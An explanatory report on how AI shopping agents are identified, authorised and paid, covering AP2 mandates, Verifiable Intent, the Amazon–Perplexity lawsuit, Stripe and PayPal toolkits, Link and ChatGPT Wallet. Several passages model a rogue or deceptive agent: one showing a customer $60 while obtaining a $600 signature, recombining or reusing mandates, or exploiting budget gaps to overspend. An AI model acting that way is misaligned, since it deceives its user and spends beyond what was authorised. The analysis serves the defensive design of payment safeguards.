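People can read a shop's website without giving their name. If shops demand credentials from agents, people who browse through an agent lose that freedom, and shops that compare identifiers could link one person's visits across the web. This hardly matters when an agent buys the lamp, because the shop needs a delivery address and the bank already knows the cardholder. It matters more when someone sends an agent to compare prices for a medicine or a divorce lawyer. VentureBeat notes that much of the AI traffic retailers see is browsing and research, so for many of these visits nobody needs to know the visitor's name.

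One approach is to identify the company but not the user. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual could be used to track that person, and prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. This protects users' privacy well, but a shop can't use the signature to tell an honest customer from a fraudster who uses the same agent.

KYAPay relies on pseudonyms instead. By default, the credential identifies the principal only by a made-up identifier, and the issuer must use a different one at each shop so that shops cannot match the identifiers. The credential may include a name, email address or phone number only if the shop requires it for the task and the principal agrees. This protection has gaps, which Agarwal and Jones partly acknowledge. The agent's name is the same at every shop, so a personal agent with an unusual name can be followed from one to another. Shops "should not"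 demand names from visitors who are only browsing, but the draft doesn't forbid it, and a customer who refuses may not get in.

Pseudonyms also require the issuer to record each credential and the shop it was for, so the issuer builds up the history that the shops cannot. A court might need that history to trace a fraud, but a hacker or an intrusive government would want it too. Card issuers already hold similar records, but only of purchases. An issuer whose credentials agents present while browsing would also know where people looked without buying anything.

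### Amazon and Perplexity

All these schemes assume that the shop is willing to deal with agents it can recognise. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent it doesn't want in its store at all. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorized to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

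Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart, arguing that Perplexity's Assistant was a security risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to stop its customers from using agents because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

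On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. It found that users' permission to enter their accounts was probably not enough, because Amazon had not given its permission. According to Retail Insight Network, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August.

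The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore held that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

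The ruling favoured Perplexity but did not give agents a right to shop anywhere. The judges ruled only on the two anti-hacking laws and the facts before them. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider's servers contact the shop directly. Claims based on contract or other legal grounds remain open, and the court wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon can also still block agents by technical means, as it has done with Meta's Muse. For now, a shop can turn away an agent even if the agent's user has consented, but it may not be able to use anti-hacking law against the agent's provider if the agent gets in anyway.

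That gives agent providers a reason not to sign their agents' requests. Signing helps at shops that welcome agents, but other shops can easily block an agent that signs, while one that passes for its user's browser may get through.

The ruling also makes the user responsible for the visit, at least under these two laws. In comments below McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the possibility that Amazon might bring claims against Perplexity's customers instead.

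The lawsuit continues. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

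On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended case but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The device could matter under the appeal court's reasoning, because if Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly when someone uses the Assistant on a phone, it is harder to argue that only the user has accessed the store.

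## How does a signed mandate prove what the human allowed?

Even if the lamp shop recognises the agent and lets it in, the shop has no evidence that the customer asked for this lamp at this price. Visa compares each charge with an instruction the customer approved, but it does so inside its own system, which the shop can't see. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the agent carries the approval as a mandate, a signed digital record that a shop or payment company can check for itself.

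Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. The original version had an intent mandate for the customer's request, a cart mandate for the final basket, and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Many web pages still describe that version, but version 0.2 replaced it in April 2026 and has only checkout and payment mandates. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, a key addition was support for purchases that an agent makes while the customer is away.

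AP2 adds proof of permission to a card or stablecoin payment but doesn't move the money itself. A separate shopping protocol handles product listings, baskets and delivery.

### Which roles an AI model may play

The specification itself, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | May an AI model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, fills the cart and carries out the purchase | Yes, normally |
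| Merchant | Supplies and signs the cart, then fulfils the order | Yes |
| Credential provider | Holds the customer's payment details, as a digital wallet does, and releases them for an approved purchase | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment on the merchant's behalf | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the mandate and obtains their approval | No |

The trusted surface has to be ordinary software because an AI model controlling the screen could show the customer $60 while getting a signature for $600. Ordinary software must also do all the checking, even at a shop that uses an AI model to talk to the agent. The specification treats every AI model involved, including the customer's own, as a possible attacker.

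One company may play several roles, or all five. For example, the company that provides the shopping agent can build the trusted surface into the same app, and a shop can process its own payments. The bank that issued the card is not among the five, though it still approves or declines the charge. Others may pass the payment mandate on to the bank, but it has nothing to verify under the specification.

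### Approving a purchase, or approving limits

A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card, and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Because the two are separate, the merchant needs fewer payment details and the payment companies don't need to see the basket.

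Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate approves one specific purchase, and an open mandate sets limits on a future one. Shops and payment companies always receive a closed mandate. They also receive the open mandate if the customer wasn't there to approve the purchase.

When the customer is present, the agent fills a cart with the $60 lamp and the shop signs it, which commits the shop to supplying the lamp on those terms. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and passes them to the trusted surface. The customer reviews and confirms the details there, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase. The agent then gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate, and the shop checks the mandate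 against its cart before charging the card. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page, where the customer deals directly with the shop, can often do the same job.

Mandates add more when the customer is away. AP2's documentation gives the example of someone who wants to buy a pair of shoes as soon as the price falls below $100. The agent first has to state its interpretation of the request. The customer approves this on the trusted surface, which signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The customer then leaves, and when the price falls below $100, the agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.

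The limits in an open mandate must be rules that software can check. For the checkout, the specification defines a list of allowed shops and a list of acceptable products. The product list can offer alternatives. For example, if it allows one pair of shoes in either red or blue, a cart with both pairs fails. For the payment, the limits can cover the payee, the card, the amount, the date, the number of repeats and the total budget.

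The defined limits can't fully express some ordinary requests. In another of the documentation's examples, a customer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A defined limit can cover the price, but none covers closeness to a stage. The agent would have to list the acceptable tickets one by one, or the companies involved would have to agree on a new kind of limit. A shop that isn't sure what the customer would accept can require the customer to come back and approve the final order.

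Even a clear limit may not be what the customer asked for. The agent drafts the mandate from a conversation with the customer, and the specification doesn't cover how it should do this. If the customer wanted a men's size 9 and the agent wrote down a women's size 9, the customer's main protection is to notice the mistake on the screen before approving. The signature will be valid even if the customer approves without reading.

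### A $199 pair of shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a full set of sample mandates for buying limited-edition gold sneakers. The customer approves two open mandates. The open checkout mandate allows one pair, in women's size 9, from one shop, Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to the same shop. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after one hour.

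The agent then fills a cart with one pair of the sneakers, and the shop signs the cart, which lists a price of $199, standard shipping and 30 days for returns. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate for the signed cart and a closed payment mandate for $199 from a card ending in 4242. In the sample, it does this within 20 seconds of the customer's approval, but it could have waited most of the hour.

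A thief or a misbehaving agent might try to combine the four mandates and the signed cart in ways the customer never approved. AP2 prevents this with hashes, which are short codes computed from a document, like the digest in a signed web request. The same document always gives the same code, changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct another document with the same code.

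Both closed mandates contain the hash of the signed cart, which begins "NivWhu" in the sample, and this links the payment to that cart. If someone copied the closed payment mandate and tried to use it to pay for a different cart, the hashes would not match.

The open payment mandate also contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, so the permission to spend $200 applies only to these shoes. Without that hash, the agent could use the permission to buy something else from Demo Merchant.

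The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so only software with the matching private key can sign a valid closed mandate under them. Each closed mandate also includes the hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can later pair it with a more permissive open mandate, such as a permission to spend $500 that the same customer gave for another task.

Each verifier checks a different part of this.

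| Who checks | What they receive | What they check, besides the signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Open and closed payment mandates | $199 is within the $200 limit, and Demo Merchant is an allowed payee |
| Merchant | Open and closed checkout mandates | The hash matches the cart it signed, the cart holds one pair of the right shoes, and the shop is on the allowed list |
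| Merchant payment processor | The payment mandates, inside the payment token | The payment belongs to this cart and this shopping task |

A verifier that finds a limit it doesn't understand must treat the check as failed. Otherwise, an agent could escape a limit by shopping somewhere with outdated software. When the purchase succeeds, the merchant signs a receipt for the checkout and the payment processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate.

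Hashes also hide information. If the customer would accept the shoes from any of three shops, the open mandate holds a hash in place of each shop's name. The agent reveals only the name that the current shop has to check, so that shop doesn't learn the names of the other two.

The $200 limit may be harder to hide. It is in the payment mandate, not the checkout mandate, so a shop that reads only the checkout mandate doesn't learn that the customer would have paid another dollar. But UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* covers the Universal Commerce Protocol, which merchants use to sell inside Google's AI products, and there the payment mandate passes through the shop as part of the payment token. The shop may be able to read the limit unless it is encrypted, and a shop that processes its own payments has to read it. The shop could then raise its prices towards the limit when the agent returns.

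### The largest possible loss

The shoe mandates cover a single purchase, so the customer loses at most $200 even if the shoes are worthless, provided the agent uses the permission only once. The specification forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But this rule depends on the agent's own software obeying it. The credential provider and the payment companies are allowed to refuse a second attempt, but they don't have to.

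Repeated purchases need more limits. Suppose a customer lets an agent buy household supplies every month. An open payment mandate can set a cap on each payment, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The largest possible loss is then whichever is smaller:

- the cap on each payment multiplied by the number of payments
- the total budget

The documentation's examples include a monthly permission for up to 12 payments and a budget of $1,000. Adding the $200 cap from the shoe example gives these results.

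| Limits in the open payment mandate | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| $200 per payment, every month | $200 a month until the mandate expires |
| $200 per payment, every month, at most 12 payments | $2,400 |
| $200 per payment, every month, at most 12 payments, $1,000 budget | $1,000 |

With all the limits in place, a rogue agent would need five months to spend the $1,000, which gives the customer time to notice. If the cap were $50, 12 payments would total only $600, so the budget would make no difference. A permission to pay "on demand", which is also allowed, is dangerous if it sets no maximum number of payments and no budget. Each payment would stay within the cap, but the total would have no limit.

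A verifier can check the cap by looking at a single payment, but checking the number of payments or the budget requires a record of earlier payments. The documentation says that each approved payment must be added to a running total to check the budget, but it does not say who should keep that total. The credential provider is the obvious choice because it releases the token for each payment, but the mandate may allow two cards held by different credential providers. If each provider counts only its own payments, an agent could spend the full $1,000 budget through each of them, for a total of $2,000.

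The documentation is also unclear about units. In the sample mandates, $199 appears as 19900, in cents, but the budget example shows 1000.00 with no unit. If one company's software wrote a $1,000 budget in cents and another's read it as dollars, the budget would become $100,000. The cap and the number of payments would still limit the loss to $2,400, which is a good reason to set all three limits. However, the rule for repeats could be read as allowing a thirteenth payment, which would raise the possible loss.

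These sums apply to a single mandate. A customer who leaves five shopping tasks running, each with a $200 limit, could lose $1,000. The documentation recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, and that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A mandate to buy shoes that are on sale now can expire quickly, but a customer waiting for a price to fall may need one that lasts for weeks.

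### Who vouches for the human?

A valid signature on a mandate doesn't by itself show that a human approved it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to establish that.

A user credential is a digital credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the customer in advance. The customer's wallet app holds the credential and acts as the trusted surface. When the customer approves a mandate, the wallet signs it with the credential's key. The shop relies on the issuer's assurance that the wallet signs only after obtaining proper consent. The customer can use one credential with many agents, and the shop doesn't have to know or trust any of them.

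The documentation's sample for this model is an order for a $150 pet rabbit. The wallet reveals the last four digits of the card, the card network and a reference number for the credential, but no name, so the shop doesn't learn from the credential who the customer is. The issuer should be able to look it up. If the issuer is the customer's bank, it has already done a KYC check, and the chain starts with an identified person or company. AP2 doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves issuing credentials to other standards and sets no identity check of its own, so the credential's reliability depends on what its issuer checked.

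The alternative is a trusted agent provider, where the company that provides the agent shows the mandate on its own approval screen, gets the customer's consent and signs with the company's key. It must prevent the agent from accessing that key. This model is easier to launch because the customer doesn't need a credential, but every shop and payment company has to decide which agent providers it trusts. As with Visa's directory of approved agents, this probably favours large, well-known companies.

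In this model, the chain starts with a company's assertion that somebody pressed a button. In the shoe example, the open mandates are signed with a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1", the shop signs the cart, and the agent signs the closed mandates, but the customer signs nothing. The provider may have asked for a fingerprint and kept careful records, but the shop can't tell this from the mandate. A dishonest provider, or a thief who had stolen its key, could produce an identical-looking mandate without any customer being involved.

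A mandate from a trusted agent provider therefore gives an investigator the name of a company, which may not know who its users are. This matters less for a card payment, because the card's issuer knows the cardholder regardless of who signed the mandate. If the payment comes from a wallet that nobody has linked to a person, the agent provider's records might be the only ones that could identify the user.

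AP2 mentions other options, such as directly trusting a passkey or a key built into the user's device. Here too, a bank or another company would have to link the key to a customer.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links identity, intent and action. It confirms which cardholder authorised the agent, what they told it to do, and what then happened between the agent and the shop. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, the project's public description, lists it as draft version 0.1.

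Verifiable Intent uses the same kind of credential as AP2's mandates, but arranges it in three layers. According to Legal Context Protocol, the issuer first signs a credential that links the consumer's identity to a payment instrument and lasts for about a year. The user then signs limits on what the agent may do, including the amount. Pico (2026), writing on a software vendor's blog, describes the chain as running from the issuer to the user to the agent. Both are outside accounts of Mastercard's draft, but they agree with each other and with Fourez's summary.

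AP2 and Verifiable Intent differ mainly in where the chain begins. AP2 lets an agent provider vouch for its own users, whereas Verifiable Intent, according to these accounts, starts with the company that issued the card or other payment instrument. Verifiable Intent therefore provides the stronger link to an accountable person, because its record leads back to an institution that should know its customer. Anonymous prepaid cards could still be a weak point if their issuers took part.

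AP2 sets out who sends what to whom during a purchase and who has to check it, while Verifiable Intent concentrates on the record of permission. Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2, other shopping protocols and other payment networks. A shop could follow AP2's steps and receive a permission that began with the customer's bank. Fourez also applies the idea to companies, such as one that lets a system handle procurement or pay a supplier abroad.

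Mastercard published the specification and sample code on the day of the announcement and said it would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay in the following months. Shops would then be able to see whether the customer had approved the final basket and, if not, decide whether to ask for confirmation before sending the goods.

### Mandates as evidence

If the customer later complains that the agent bought the wrong shoes, someone has to reconstruct what happened. The merchant and the shopping agent should both be able to produce the checkout mandate and its receipt. The shopping agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor should all be able to produce the payment mandate and its receipt.

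An investigator first recalculates the hash of the signed cart and checks that it appears in both closed mandates. They then repeat the checks of limits and signatures that the shop and the payment companies made at the time of the purchase, and confirm that each receipt contains the hash of the right closed mandate. If everything matches, the records show which cart the shop offered, which limits the trusted surface approved, and which purchase the agent signed. A card network could compare these records with the customer's complaint. If the customer had approved a women's size 9 and the shop sent a men's size 9, the shop was at fault.

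UCP's guide says companies may need to verify a mandate months after the sale, by which time it will have passed through several systems that may each have stored it slightly differently. Even an extra space would change the hash, so UCP requires every system to put the data into one standard form before signing or checking it. Once a shop and an agent's platform have agreed to use mandates for a checkout, UCP also bars both from switching back to an unprotected checkout.

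AP2 describes its records as "non-repudiable", meaning that signers can't credibly deny having signed. That holds for the shop, which signed the cart, but less so for the customer in the shoe example, who signed nothing and can say that the agent provider never asked. The dispute would then depend on the provider's own logs. With a user credential, the customer would have to explain why their own wallet signed the mandate, which is harder, though they could say their phone was stolen.

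The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep the records, how an investigator obtains them, or who wins a dispute. It suggests that a future version could use the cart's hash as a reference number for requesting the checkout mandate automatically. For now, a card network with only the payment mandate would know that the customer had allowed up to $200 for Demo Merchant, but would have to ask the shop or the agent what was in the cart. Card rules and the law determine who bears the loss, and AP2 doesn't change them.

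The card's issuer may have even less evidence. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has published for comment a draft framework that would give the companies involved in an agent's card payment a way to obtain that information. The framework could allow the evidence in a mandate to reach the issuing bank, which decides whether to approve the charge and usually receives the complaint first.

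### The move to the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent as starting points for common standards. According to FIDO Alliance (2026), a payments group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review both contributions and develop specifications for purchases by agents. A new authentication group will work on how users delegate tasks to agents securely and how a service can tell that an agent acts for an authenticated user. Its chairs come from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy company CVS Health, and one of its vice-chairs comes from Amazon.

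Visa and Mastercard share the payments group, which helps because a mandate that only one network accepted would be of limited use to a shop. Amazon's position is more awkward, since it is helping to write rules for recognising agents while fighting Perplexity's agent in court. The two activities are still compatible, because a shop that can reliably tell agents apart can admit those it has agreements with and turn the others away.

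The alliance's review could change a lot, because version 0.2 still has unresolved problems. UCP's guide notes that AP2 is inconsistent about which signature methods a shop may use for the cart. One passage rules out Ed25519, the method in Cloudflare's example of a signed web request, and another would allow it if the cart contained enough unpredictable data. If the stricter passage stands, a shop that uses Ed25519 elsewhere will need a separate key for its carts. The mandates also depend on other unfinished work. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), which defines the credential format, was still a draft in August, and the method for linking an open mandate to a closed one comes from an individual draft by one engineer.

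There is little evidence yet of how signed mandates perform in real shops. Google's sample agents for AP2 use mock payment companies, so developers can try the protocol without moving money. Google expects users to start delegating purchases to agents soon, and says AP2 will become critical when they do.

The current version of the specification notes that one agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but it doesn't define how. If a customer's general assistant handed the shoe purchase to an agent that specialises in sneakers, the specialist couldn't sign the closed mandates, because the open ones contain only the assistant's public key. The assistant could sign for whatever the specialist chose, but the record would then show the assistant as the buyer and omit the specialist. The assistant could instead give the specialist its private key, but then nobody could tell from a signature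 which of the two agents had made a purchase.

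## How do Stripe, PayPal and OpenAI give an agent money to spend?

Developers can already let an agent handle money without waiting for shops to accept signed mandates. Stripe and PayPal, which process payments for online businesses, publish toolkits that connect an AI model to a Stripe or PayPal account. Stripe also runs a wallet from which consumers can fund an agent, and OpenAI launched its own wallet in November 2026. A toolkit runs on a business's account, so the business is on record for what the agent does, whereas the consumer is on record when an agent uses a wallet, because the wallet charges the consumer's card.

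### Toolkits that run on a business's account

The toolkits use function calling. The developer gives the model a list of functions, with a description of each and the details each one needs. The model writes out a function's name and details, and the developer's software sends the request to Stripe or PayPal, since the model can't carry out the function itself.

Most of the functions listed for Stripe's and PayPal's agent toolkits collect money or keep records. Stripe's functions cover customers, products, prices, payment links, invoices, refunds and the account's balance, according to Glama, a directory of AI tools. If the shop that sells the $60 lamp had its own agent, that agent could send a buyer a link to pay $60 and refund the money if the lamp arrived broken. PayPal's *Agent toolkit* covers orders, invoices, subscriptions, shipment tracking, transaction details and disputes, and MCP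 Directory's *PayPal Agent Toolkit* also lists refunds. Stripe's toolkit can also give an agent money to spend by issuing single-use virtual debit cards, according to *Agents Open the Wallet*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Every request uses the developer's credentials, so Stripe and PayPal treat it as the account holder's own. Stripe's toolkit needs "your account's secret key", according to Glama's *Stripe Agent Toolkit*, and PayPal's needs the developer's PayPal access token. Both companies have to identify a business before it can take real payments, so they can trace a refund made by the lamp shop's agent to the shop, but not to the person who prompted it. That person may be an employee or a stranger typing into the shop's chat window, and only the shop's own logs could show who it was.

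The developer can limit what the agent may do through the toolkit's settings and, with Stripe, by using a restricted key. Stripe's sample code enables only the creation of payment links, while PayPal's sample setup enables every function but uses a test environment where no real money moves. The settings are fairly weak protection because they apply only inside the toolkit, and any software that obtains the full secret key can send other requests to Stripe directly. A restricted key is safer because Stripe itself refuses requests that the key doesn't cover.

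These permissions limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but not the amounts. An agent with permission to make refunds can make any refund the account could make, unless the developer adds a limit or asks a human to approve each one.

### Cards that a business issues to its agents

Companies that want agents to spend more regularly can use Issuing for agents, which Stripe launched on 29 April 2026. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that a business can create single-use cards, set permissions for each card and check each charge for fraud as it comes in. The business decides when an agent may move money and whether anyone has to approve it first.

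A developer might use these cards for its own company's purchases, in which case the company is both the principal and the party on record. Hill also suggests that a marketplace could give cards to its sellers so that their agents can pay suppliers. The marketplace is then Stripe's direct customer and designs the sellers' sign-up process. How easily an investigator could trace a purchase to the right seller would depend partly on how carefully the marketplace had designed that process.

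### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, along with Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. With the protocol, the agent spends the user's money through a checkout that the merchant has built for agents. If the lamp shop had one, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent opens a checkout session by sending the shop the item and the buyer's details. The shop replies with the price and the delivery options.
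2. The agent adds the address and the chosen delivery. The shop recalculates the total and marks the session as ready for payment.
3. The user checks the order and confirms it, using a card saved in ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT sends the card details to the shop's payment processor, together with an "allowance" that limits their use. The processor returns a payment token.
5. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop, which charges it through its processor.

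Stripe calls its version a shared payment token. The sample allowance in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* permits one charge of up to $100 by one merchant, for one checkout session, before a set date. For the lamp, the maximum would be $60. A thief who copied the token couldn't use it at another shop, and the lamp shop couldn't charge it twice. Like Visa's checks, though, the allowance wouldn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong lamp.

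These limits resemble those in an AP2 payment mandate, but the customer signs nothing. The payment processor relies on the AI platform to report that the customer confirmed. *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, documentation from another payment processor, Checkout.com, requires the platform to attach a code computed with a secret key, which shows that the request came from that platform and wasn't altered in transit. Platforms also have to contact Checkout.com before they can join. An investigator could therefore find the company behind the agent, and the bank that issued the card would know who the cardholder is.

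The shop remains the seller. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI is not the "merchant of record" (the business that legally makes the sale), and the shop still handles refunds and disputed charges.

### Why Instant Checkout failed

Fortune (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout. American users could buy from Etsy sellers straight away, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow soon.

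Very few merchants sold through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that on 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including tools other than ChatGPT. OpenAI ended the first version of the feature the same month. In a statement quoted by The Keyword, it said that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* instead attributes the change to retailers balking at a 4% fee. Both explanations are plausible, and a shop also had to do technical work before it could make a sale.

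The protocol continued after the feature ended. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) expected it to support other kinds of purchases as OpenAI turned to retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT, such as Target's. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a creator alongside Stripe and OpenAI, and the payment company Adyen also supports the protocol.

PayPal's plans for ChatGPT also depended on Instant Checkout. Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT* describes an agreement to add PayPal's wallet to Instant Checkout from 2026, with its usual buyer protection and help with disputes. PayPal is not among the partners OpenAI named in November for its own wallet. PaymentsJournal reports that Perplexity users can pay with PayPal or its sister service Venmo once they have chosen a product.

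### Typing a one-time card number into an ordinary form

If few shops will build a checkout for agents, agents can instead be given a way to pay through the checkouts shops already have. Stripe does this with Link, a service that stores people's payment details and has more than 200 million users, according to Hill. Link's wallet for agents is built on Issuing for agents, and the two launched on the same day.

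Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* gives the example of an agent buying a $35 book. It finds the book and sends Link a "spend request" with the amount, the seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters. The customer reads the request in Link's app or on its website and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. Link puts a hold on the customer's real card for $35 and gives the agent a new card number, which the agent types into the shop's form with the customer's name and billing address. In Stripe's sample, the card has an expiry date in 2029 but stops working 12 hours after the request.

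The card form doesn't show the shop that an agent is buying, though Link warns that some sites' bot filters may block the purchase. Mastercard accepts such numbers only as an interim step. The customer's bank can still see which shop was paid in some cases, since a charge may appear on the statement as "LINK*" followed by the merchant's name.

Link offers two other ways to pay. An agent can get a shared payment token for a seller whose software accepts one directly, including through Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol, which is for payments between programs. On some Stripe checkout pages, the agent can also complete the whole payment step by putting a "Link pay token" in a field hidden from human shoppers. In both cases Link identifies the seller itself. When the agent uses a card number, Link takes the seller's name and web address from the agent. Link still controls the approval screen,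 but an AI model may have written the description the customer reads there.

The approval covers only the amount. If the price goes up, for example because the shop adds shipping late in the checkout, the agent has to ask for approval again. Link tells customers that they are responsible for everything their agent buys, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one they saw.

Link doesn't accept a password for approvals, so an agent that knew the customer's password still couldn't approve its own request. If the customer's bank requires a 3-D Secure check, the agent sends the customer a link to complete it, and the request resumes once the customer has done so. This is better than the usual practice with certified agents, where shops skip the check or ignore its failure.

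Stripe's pages are inconsistent about whether the customer has to approve every purchase. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes an option to approve a budget and let the agent handle the rest. According to Link's help page, every purchase needs a fingerprint or face scan, and the developer documentation also describes one approval for each request. At launch, Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. The budget option may be an early version of that plan, or Stripe may have advertised it before it was available, so it is safer to assume that each purchase needs approval.

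Link doesn't publish a standard spending limit. The limit varies with the customer's buying history and with the agent, it resets daily, and the customer can't raise it. Developers can look up how much a customer can spend in a single purchase, in a day and in 30 days, and any of these amounts may be unlimited.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI also moved towards existing checkouts. In June 2026 it made an agreement with Visa that would let users cap spending, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide when it needed approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and disputed charges, which OpenAI had struggled with.

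OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) followed on 13 November, with American Express and Mastercard as partners alongside Visa. The wallet is available first in dots, OpenAI's personal agents. A user adds a card once, and the bank may ask for a one-time check. When the agent is ready to buy, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token, which the agent enters in the shop's normal checkout.

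This works much like Link's one-time number in the shop's payment form, but the card network issues it and can therefore recognise an agent's purchase. OpenAI has also published a guide in which it asks shops to check agents' signed web requests. A shop's fraud software may still reject a valid token, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). OpenAI is working on this problem with several fraud-prevention and payment companies, including Stripe. These measures don't help at companies that refuse purchasing agents outright, which now include Delta, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

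OpenAI calls this the first wallet that hides card details from agents, requires a security check for every purchase, and preserves card rewards and protections. Link's help page also describes hidden card details and the security check, so any claim to be first probably depends on the rewards and protections.

The spending caps in the Visa announcement are not yet available. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* says they are not part of the initial rollout, although Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* reported that users could already set limits. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* says OpenAI expects to add the controls, so that users could approve purchases in advance within a spending limit, a category or a period. For now a human approves each purchase, which creates a record of what the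 user authorised.

Only American adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card can use the wallet. They are a small fraction of the 1.2 billion people who OpenAI says use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI does not yet take a cut of purchases, which removes one of the retailers' objections to Instant Checkout.

### Identity checks, limits and withdrawal

The products differ most in how much they leave to the developer.

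| Product | Identity check | Published default limit | Human approval of each purchase | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe and PayPal toolkits | On the business that owns the account, not on the end user | None | Only if the developer requires it | The developer cancels the key or access token |
| Issuing for agents | The business is Stripe's customer and designs the sign-up for its own users | None; the business sets limits for each card | The business decides | The business cancels the card |
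| Agentic Commerce Protocol, as in Instant Checkout | The bank's earlier check on the cardholder | None; each token has its own maximum | Yes | The token works once and has an expiry date |
| Link's wallet for agents | Identification details and a passkey, and sometimes a social security number | No figure; varies by customer and agent | Yes, by fingerprint or face scan | The customer disconnects the agent in the Link app, which also ends its unused cards |
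| ChatGPT Wallet | The bank's earlier check on the cardholder, sometimes with a new one-time check | None | Yes, by a security check | The user refuses the next request; each token needs a new approval |

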